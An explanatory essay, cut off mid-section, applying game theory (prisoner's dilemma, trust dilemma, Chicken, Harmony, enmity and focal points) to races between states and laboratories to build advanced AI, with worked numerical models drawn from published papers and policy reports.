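# Cooperation among groups with conflicting values for advanced AI: the prisoner's dilemma, free-riding and focal points

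## What does it mean to cooperate or defect over advanced AI?

The problem of cooperation over advanced AI is how groups with different goals can restrain a competition that endangers all of them. A group can be a company, a state, a movement or a research team. Advanced AI usually means either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, or superintelligence, a system that would far outdo them. A group cooperates if it goes slowly enough to do the safety work, expecting its rivals to do the same, and defects if it races to build as fast as possible. Both terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

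Suppose two groups can each build a very powerful AI. Each wants its AI to serve its own idea of a good future, and each can finish sooner by skimping on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this case. Every team has some capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level; otherwise there is a disaster.

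In an example with invented numbers, both teams have capability 1 and safety 0.9. They tie with a score (capability minus safety) of 0.1, and whichever wins has a 10% risk of causing a disaster. If one team drops its safety to 0.8, it wins outright, but the risk doubles to 20%. The other team can work this out too, so it considers dropping to 0.7. Neither team wants a disaster, but safety can keep falling this way even if neither is reckless.

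### Control, aims and risk

Three kinds of disagreement can drive such a race, and people debating AI policy tend to conflate them. Groups can disagree about control (who gives the AI its orders), aims (what the AI should be for), or risk (how large a chance of disaster is worth accepting to have the AI, or to have it first).

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the usual American case for racing. In this argument, AGI would give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination, so an authoritarian state must not get there first. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both argued along these lines in 2024, and the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. The argument combines a fear that is mostly about aims (what an authoritarian government would do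 with the AI) with a remedy about control (the American side should have it), and includes little about how much danger to accept along the way.

People with the same aims can still come into conflict over who controls advanced AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that a world dominated by a liberal democracy would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. They still oppose a US race to build advanced AI, partly because the few people in charge of the winning system would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as the US would have over its rivals. Control might rest with one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment.

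A state's choice also depends on how it weighs the risks of building and abstaining. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that sees a 10% chance of its own superintelligence escaping control and threatening human survival. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance of its rival building one, and it considers the rival's dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, because that risk is smaller. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than subjection could refuse at the same odds. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view of the fear that the first atomic test might vaporize the atmosphere, holding that it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

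Two groups can share values and still race. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its half. The service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, or 2 if they tied. At 7 and 7, both score 9. If one drops to 6, it scores 10 and leaves the other with 6. The other then does best by going to 5, and they keep undercutting each other until both offer 0 and score 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that, if the scale has enough steps, the agents' goals can be as close to identical as one likes and the outcome is still the same. Two AI laboratories could be in this position if they agreed about everything except which of them should get the historical credit.

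Groups that detest each other's values can also avoid cutting corners on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that each consider the other's success no better than a disaster still choose full safety when neither knows its own or its rival's capability, and when the range of possible capabilities is at least twice as wide as the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Under those conditions, a team gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger.

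### Four payoffs, four games

Game theorists describe a choice between racing and holding back with four payoffs, which score how well each outcome serves a group's goals, whether or not those goals are selfish. Most textbooks and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) label these payoffs T, R, P and S. T (temptation) is what a group gets from racing alone, R (reward) is what it gets if both groups hold back, P (punishment) is what it gets if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) is what it gets from holding back alone.

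The other essential term is equilibrium, a set of choices from which no group gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care more about sitting together than about which shop they sit in. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop. An equilibrium is stable, but it may not be the best outcome available, and when there are two, the theory does not predict which one the friends will reach.

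Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent the race to AGI as its advocates see it. The first number in each cell is Group A's payoff and the second is Group B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both racing is the only equilibrium, and it gives them 2 each, when they would get 3 each if both held back. A game with payoffs in this order, T > R > P > S (here 4 > 3 > 2 > 0), is called a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet.

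Well-meaning groups can also face a prisoner's dilemma if they care about somewhat different things. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each counts 40,000 units of good done. If both clean their own streets, each counts 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first counts 50,000 and the second 20,000. Each fund does better by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does, so both clean streets.

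The argument about A and B depends only on the order of the payoffs, and small changes in that order produce different games. Swapping T with R turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, swapping P with S turns it into Chicken, and making both swaps turns it into Harmony. The numbers below illustrate these games by rearranging the 4, 3, 2 and 0 from the table above.

| Game | T | R | P | S | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Equilibria |
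|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | race | race | both race |
| Trust dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | hold back | race | both hold back; both race |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | race | hold back | one races, the other holds back |
| Harmony | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | hold back | hold back | both hold back |

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Its older name is the stag hunt, after a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Neither hunter gains by leaving a partner who stays, but the hunt can still fail if either doubts that the other will stay. With the illustrative numbers, a group that thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or race expects 2 from holding back (half of 4 and half of 0) and 2.5 from racing (half of 3 and half of 2), so it races.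 This result depends on the size of the numbers and not just their order, so the group would hold back if mutual restraint were worth enough more.

Chicken is named after a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. The worst outcome is for both sides to race, so each would yield if it were sure the other would not, and each has a reason to appear unwilling to yield. In Harmony, holding back is best for each side whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. Roussel and colleagues, who model two states choosing between a race to superintelligence and a pause, call their version of this "Safe Harmony". It arises when both states think losing control would be so harmful that they have nothing to gain from racing.

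Researchers dispute which of the four games fits AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the prisoner's dilemma in order to argue against it, and Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. Even people with no position to defend can find it hard to pick one game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model found real strategic interaction between several actors in 604 entries, and matched those to three games each on average. Its instructions were to match generously, which raises that figure. Still, a sentence such as "states are racing to build AI" does not settle what each state would most like to happen.

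The tables are also simplified. In reality, there are usually more than two groups, each group can choose among many degrees of caution, and groups rarely know each other's payoffs.

### Enmity, free-riding and focal points

Enmity, written e, is the share of a victory's value that a group loses when a rival wins safely instead. Armstrong and colleagues score a group's own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. At e = 0 the group does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. They leave out values above 1, which would describe groups that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

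Free-riding is benefiting from something while leaving others to provide it. For example, a person who refuses a vaccine and relies on other people's vaccinations to prevent an epidemic is a free-rider.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, distinguishes free-riders from "foul dealers", whose defection leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. For example, if everyone agrees to disarm and one person keeps his weapons, he can subjugate the rest. A company that leaves expensive safety research to its competitors is free-riding. A state that secretly races towards a decisive advantage while its rivals keep to a pause looks much more like a foul dealer, and trusting it is far more dangerous than trusting a free-rider.

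A focal point is an option that people choose because each expects the others to find it the obvious one. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960. He asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Many of his students picked the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station, at noon according to the American Economic Association, though the spot was no better than many others. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview with Steelman, he explained that he was teaching at Yale in the 1950s, when most students in New England went to all-male or all-female colleges. Couples met in New York, and every train went to Grand Central. What people find obvious depends on their shared history, so it can change, and later students almost never gave that answer.

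Schelling believed that the same thing happens when people can talk. Negotiators usually have many possible bargains that both sides would prefer to no bargain, and something has to lead them to expect the same one. Rivals over AI would face that problem as soon as they agreed to hold back at all, because they would have to settle how far to hold back, for how long, and in favour of what.

### What "existential" adds

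Firms in a price war can face the same payoffs as the two groups in the table, but a price war doesn't pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its own future.

When an AI escapes control, every group loses, including its developer, whereas a rival's victory is a loss for one side and a gain for the other. Roussel and colleagues call the shared loss a "public cost" and let it exceed the value of winning, which they set at 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly distinguishes the risks that the United States could lose a race or provoke a war that might turn nuclear from the risk that AI itself wins, in which case all humanity loses. The shared loss gives some hope, because a group that races alone also risks its own survival, so the temptation T shrinks as the disaster looks likelier or worse.

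The loss is also permanent, which makes cooperation harder. People ordinarily keep their bargains largely because they will meet again and cheats can expect to be punished. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this doesn't help with nuclear war, which is fought only once. Rivals who catch a racing group early can still retaliate. But if the race ends in extinction, nobody is left to punish the group that caused it, and that group is gone too, so the threat of later retaliation doesn't deter it from taking the risk.

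Whether rival groups will hold back depends on which game they are in, how much extra danger a group will accept to keep a hated rival from winning, and what can replace punishment when punishment may come too late. It is also unclear why anyone would free-ride on preventing their own extinction, and whether people and AI models play these games as the theory predicts. A focal point may stop helping groups agree on the terms of a settlement once each side prefers a different one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humans would agree in wanting, if they knew more and had thought longer, might serve as common ground, but only if human groups agree on enough. Where they don't, they would need something to trade. AI developers and governments have already had chances to hold back together, and what they did is also evidence of whether rival groups will cooperate.

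## When is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma, and when is it another game?

The same two rivals can face any of the four games, depending on how dangerous they think racing is and how much they would mind losing. The small model here uses invented numbers to illustrate this and is not a published result.

Two groups each choose whether to race or hold back. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a safe win scores 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe win 1 − e, where e is enmity. If both hold back, each scores b. In the examples b is 0.8, a little less than a win, because each group has to wait for the benefits and then share them. A group that races alone always wins, but causes a disaster with probability p1. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is p2. The payoffs are then:

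- T (racing alone) = 1 − p1
- R (both holding back) = b
- P (both racing) = (1 − p2)(1 − e/2)
- S (holding back alone) = (1 − p1)(1 − e)

In the formula for P, the two racers avoid disaster with probability 1 − p2, and each then has an even chance of getting 1 or 1 − e, for an average of 1 − e/2. Two levels of risk and two levels of enmity are enough to produce all four games.

| Disaster risk: one racer, two racers | Enmity | T | R | P | S | Game |
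|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10%, 30% | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 | Chicken |
| 25%, 45% | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.15 | Trust dilemma |
| 25%, 45% | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Harmony |

A group decides whether to race against a rival that is holding back by comparing T with R. Enmity appears in neither. With b at 0.8, the group races if it thinks racing alone carries less than a 20% risk of disaster, and otherwise holds back, however much it detests the rival. This makes sense, because a rival that is holding back isn't about to win. (A group that detests its rival might also value a shared future less. That would lower b, and then enmity would matter indirectly.)

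Enmity matters when the rival is already racing, because the group then compares P, the payoff from joining in, with S, the payoff from standing aside. Joining in adds to the danger but gives the group an even chance of winning, while standing aside lets the rival win. The group joins in if its enmity is above about 0.36 at the lower level of risk, or above about 0.42 at the higher level.

### How bad a disaster has to be

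The 20% border depends on the choice of b. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives a general formula for the border. Let W be how much better winning is than a pause, and D how much worse a disaster is than a pause. Building alone is then as good as pausing when the chance of disaster is W/(W + D). Below that chance the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a trust dilemma. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the border is at 50%. It falls to 10% if a disaster is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Setting b at 0.8 assumes that a disaster is 4 times as bad as winning is good.

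*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, also accounts for how much speed helps. In its model, two countries race to build AGI, and one is certain to succeed. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to its normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for catastrophic risk. If only one country accelerates, it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning, but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, which the report calls a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so a c of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma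 and a c of 3 produces a trust dilemma.

Neither of these models produces Chicken, and the LessWrong model produces Harmony only when disaster is certain. This is because in both models a second racer adds nothing to the danger, so a country whose rival is already racing loses nothing by racing too. The illustrative model gives the same result if p1 equals p2, because P is then above S at any level of enmity above zero. The post's author accepts, in reply to a comment, that the game would be Harmony across a whole range of high risks if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster. Whether it ever makes sense to hold back against a racer therefore depends partly on how much more dangerous two reckless AI projects are than one.

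*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds destabilising new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Adding existential risks that accumulate over time, however, could create conditions for cooperation. In these models, then, the threat of a large enough shared disaster can get rivals out of the prisoner's dilemma, but the models don't establish whether the real danger is that large.

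### Would a decisive advantage be worth having?

In what they call an internal critique, Katzke and Futerman try to show that advocates of racing already hold beliefs that should discourage them from it. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care above all about survival, then ask what would follow.

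The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents, or a nuclear power could still threaten to retaliate. But a rival that saw such a system coming would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman think there are only three ways to avoid such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would be very close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

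Spying makes things worse. The leader loses its lead if a rival can steal the research, but a rival that can't steal it finds attacking the project more attractive.

If advanced AI would give its builder a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would also be worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could defeat those of the country that built it. And if its abilities jumped suddenly, its developers would have little time to find new ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and claim only that it is more likely if the advocates of racing are right about the military advantage.

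All of these arguments lower T, the value of racing alone, but not necessarily below R, the value of mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think that any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer that nobody build superintelligence. I think a non-negligible chance may not be enough. A 10% chance of disaster is not negligible, but in the first row of the table it leaves racing alone worth 0.9 and mutual restraint worth 0.8. The critique also doesn't address people who expect AI to bring a large but not decisive military advantage.

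Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell of a payoff table usually belongs to the player who chooses the row. Read that way, a state facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the game is Harmony. The table shows a trust dilemma only if the second number belongs to the row player, which gives T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0. The accompanying text describes a trust dilemma, so this is presumably the intended reading.

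### How much trust is enough?

In a trust dilemma, a group will hold back only if it is sure enough that its rival will. Suppose it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q. It expects qR + (1 − q)S from holding back and qT + (1 − q)P from racing. Holding back is better when

q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

A group loses P − S if it holds back while its rival races, and R − T if it races while its rival holds back.

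With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the threshold is 1/(1 + 8), or about 11%, so a state could think its rival very likely to cheat and still do best by holding back. With the numbers from the illustrative trust dilemma, the threshold is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.05), or about 78%. A group that is 70% sure its rival will hold back would therefore race, even though it would prefer both to hold back. If the rival is also 70% sure, both race, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

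Katzke and Futerman argue that the threshold falls as the gap widens between the value of mutual restraint and the value of a mutual race, so checks on a treaty could be "far from perfect". This is true if the other two payoffs stay fixed. But the gap is also wide in the illustrative trust dilemma (0.80 against 0.33), and the threshold there is still 78%, because a group that cheats successfully gives up only 0.05. Katzke and Futerman's threshold is so low because they assume that a group that cheats successfully gets 2 when it could have had 10. They don't derive those figures from any estimate of the risks.

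The threshold is very sensitive to the risk of racing. In the next table, enmity and b both stay at 0.8 while the two risks rise together.

| Risk, one racer | Risk, two racers | T | P | S | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 41% | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 95% |
| 25% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 35% | 55% | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 48% |
| 50% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 21% |

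When a race is only just outside the prisoner's dilemma, a group must be almost certain that its rival will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. The published models show the same pattern. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the confidence needed equals the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost, which is 60% in the example with a gain of 1.8 and a cost of 3. The LessWrong post treats an agreement as feasible above a 10% risk of disaster if a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good. At a risk of 11%, its payoffs require each side to be about 90% sure that the other will cooperate. The post says that "the hard part is verification and assurance", and these figures suggest how hard that could be.

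Several writers have made the same point for a general audience. Babic and Wong (Fortune, 2026) think global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race, although the "stag" they describe is modest: avoiding dangerous misunderstandings and gaining from trade. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence even without goodwill.

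A two-part argument in the law and security journal *Just Security* has the same structure. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This is always true in Harmony, but in a trust dilemma it depends on what each state expects of the other, so there the argument relies heavily on the sequel. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

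### What moves the borders between the games

Rivals are rarely equal, but the models so far treat them as equals. Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead in their model. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Roussel and colleagues' model has four variables. The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, so it plays the same role as enmity. C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The last variable is technological uncertainty, which they describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, however, one of the two states always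 wins, and more uncertainty only makes a lead or a burst of speed matter less.

Each state either pauses, which makes it perfectly safe, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such figures measure how many researchers are worried rather than how likely the catastrophe is, so the 15% is a judgement, and the results depend on it.

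The model has four "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both states race, and no other outcome is stable. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- **Trust:** both pausing and both racing are stable, as in a trust dilemma.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

The equations in the paper's appendix define the borders between one type of game and another. The figures below come from putting numbers into those equations for two equally capable states.

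| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing against a racer is rational if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, the states are in Preemption if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, in Trust if it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and in Safe Harmony if it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. A smaller prize for winning or more uncertainty makes pausing easier. A state might pause even if its rival races, because it keeps some chance of finishing first with a safe system (about 18% in the first row).

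The Trust game covers a wide range, but how sure each state must be that the other will cooperate varies a lot within it. With the first row's settings, each must be about 79% sure if C is 2, about 48% sure if C is 3, and about 20% sure if C is 5.

Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when states are neck and neck, while an essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Both can be right under the equations. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and the other settings match the first row, the laggard will keep to a mutual pause only if C is at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 for equal states. Equal states therefore find a truce easier to keep, but they can also get stuck in a mutual race at any C up to 8.9, whereas a leader with this advantage would rather pause once C passes 1.4. If C is 3, equal states are in Trust and the unequal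 pair are in Subversion.

### The best case for racing

There are three good reasons a group might have for racing, and the models support each of them to some extent.

One argument for racing is that the rival will race anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments which took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realise that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. He thought a treaty would be extremely unstable because either side could easily break out of it. Hunter Ash, quoted at length in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argued in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act, and that if a rival built it in secret and it worked, there would be no chance to retaliate.

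Ash therefore thinks that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. The post shows that this isn't true in general, because the threshold depends on how bad a disaster would be. But this doesn't address Ash's worry about secrecy. A group that can't observe its rival will find it hard to be 78% sure of what the rival is doing, let alone 95%.

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, has made this argument too. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he claimed that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could verify its promises. The evidence about China is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and the Associated Press describes it as more interested in getting the world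 to adopt its cheaper, open models. If the game is a trust dilemma and Sacks is wrong about China, the United States could start a race that neither country wanted.

Another reason is that the risk is low. Someone who puts the danger of racing alone at 5% gets 0.95 from it, which is more than 0.8. Such a person might also think that 0.8 is too high a value for restraint. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that superintelligence could let somebody in power today live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. If b falls to 0.4 in the first row of the opening table, a mutual race (0.42) is better than mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a Deadlock. The two sides have nothing to negotiate, since both would rather race.

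The last reason is that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction. Enmity is then 1, and S is zero. A group with this view will always race if its rival does, as long as there is any chance of avoiding disaster. Even if two racers had a 90% chance of destroying everything, racing would be worth 0.05 to the group and standing aside would be worth nothing. The state in Katzke and Futerman's example, which builds superintelligence for fear of its rival, reasons this way.

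But this argument only supports matching a rival that races, though people often use it to justify starting the race. With risks of 25% and 45%, a group with enmity of 1 still gets 0.80 from mutual restraint and 0.75 from racing alone. It should therefore hold back if it is at least about 85% sure that its rival will too, though that is a lot of confidence to need.

The rival can try to reduce this fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could make other nations less likely to take extreme preventive action by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the illustrative model, a group that believed such assurances would have lower enmity, which could turn its trust dilemma into Harmony or its prisoner's dilemma into Chicken. The assurances would not stop a group that thinks racing alone is safe enough to be worth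 it.

### Perceived risk and true risk

Groups choose according to the risks they perceive. The true risks determine what happens to them afterwards.

Suppose Group A thinks the risks are 10% and 30%, Group B thinks they are 25% and 45%, and both have enmity of 0.8. A believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. B believes it is in a trust dilemma and would hold back if A did. But B knows A's estimates and expects it to race, so B races too. If B is right about the risks, each group gets a payoff of 0.33 instead of the 0.80 it would have had if both had held back. B's more accurate estimates don't help it, because A's optimism is enough to make both groups race.

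The published models leave out the case where states hold different beliefs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same assessment, and they think cooperation would require common knowledge of the risks. Roussel and colleagues use the same cost for both states and leave differing beliefs to future work.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is decent evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence about which game states think they are playing. Voters and researchers don't make the decision to race, and the people who do may see things differently.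 In addition, C measures how bad a disaster would be relative to the value of winning, so it may not rise if governments come to fear superintelligence more but also come to value winning more.

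## How does dislike of a rival's values change the risk a group will take?

A group that dislikes its rival's values has more reason to take risks to beat it, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much more. In their model, every team is already building an AI and chooses how careful to be, whereas the four-game model covered only whether a group should race.

As before, the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, and a team values a rival's safe win at 1 − e. Each team's capability is random, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling, μ. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team with no capability that ignores safety can beat a highly capable, careful team if μ is 0.5, but will nearly always lose if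 μ is 10.

### The lead a group needs before it can be careful

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader picks a safety level s, and the follower has two options:

- **Accept defeat.** The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects (1 − e)s.
- **Undercut.** The follower makes up the gap by dropping its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and expects about s − D.

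Undercutting is better for the follower if s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result but explain it only briefly. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model and work out what the follower does. If the lead is smaller than e, the follower's safety is (1 − e)D/e, which is D less than the leader's. This makes their scores equal, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

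With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether it accepts defeat or undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

Enmity therefore equals the lead a team needs before it will choose to be completely safe. Two teams with no lead drop their safety to 0 and make disaster certain, even if their enmity is only 0.01. This is hard to believe of two groups that barely mind losing to each other. The result arises because the higher score always wins, however small the margin, so a tiny cut in safety can always change the winner.

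At an enmity of 0.25, the leader gets 0.8 and the follower gets 0.6. Both would do better if they agreed to full safety and kept to it, which would give them 1 and 0.75. But the follower could break its promise, drop its safety to just under 0.8 and win, which is worth almost 0.8 to it, more than the 0.75 it would get by keeping the agreement.

A group's enmity can also fall without the group liking its rival any better, because enmity in the model depends partly on how bad the group thinks a disaster would be. Suppose a group values its own win at 1, its rival's win at 0 and a disaster at −3. On a scale where a disaster is 0 and the group's own win is 1, the rival's win is worth 0.75, so enmity is 0.25. If the group thought a disaster no worse than the rival's win, enmity would be 1. With a lead of 0.2, the risk is 20% when enmity is 0.25 and 80% when it is 1. In this model, persuading rivals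 that extinction would be worse than they think is therefore as effective as reconciling them.

### Why knowing more can be worse

The teams above know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own.

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning against one rival. If it reduces its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth e times s. But the reduction also adds danger in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance when s is μ/(2e). A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. Safety can't exceed 1 in either case.

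Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives the following risks of disaster.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0% | 13% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

It is always safest when teams don't know where they stand, because then no team learns that it is weak or that its rival is close behind.

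The other two columns are closer. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. If they also know their rival's, the winner is reckless whenever the two teams are close in capability, however strong they are. As μ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so bitter enemies are more dangerous when they can see each other's progress. But for milder rivals, with an enmity of 0.25, a lead of 0.25 is enough for full safety, so most leaders who can see their lead don't need to cut corners.

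More teams usually mean more risk. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% if teams know nothing, from 33% to 67% if they know their own capability, and from 42% to 67% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can lower the risk only when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk then falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still think the most useful way to change the number of teams is to encourage mergers.

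### Adding luck and time

In reality, a team with a slightly better score sometimes loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model through a number they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 0, the winner is random, and as decisiveness rises, the team with the higher score wins more often. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time.

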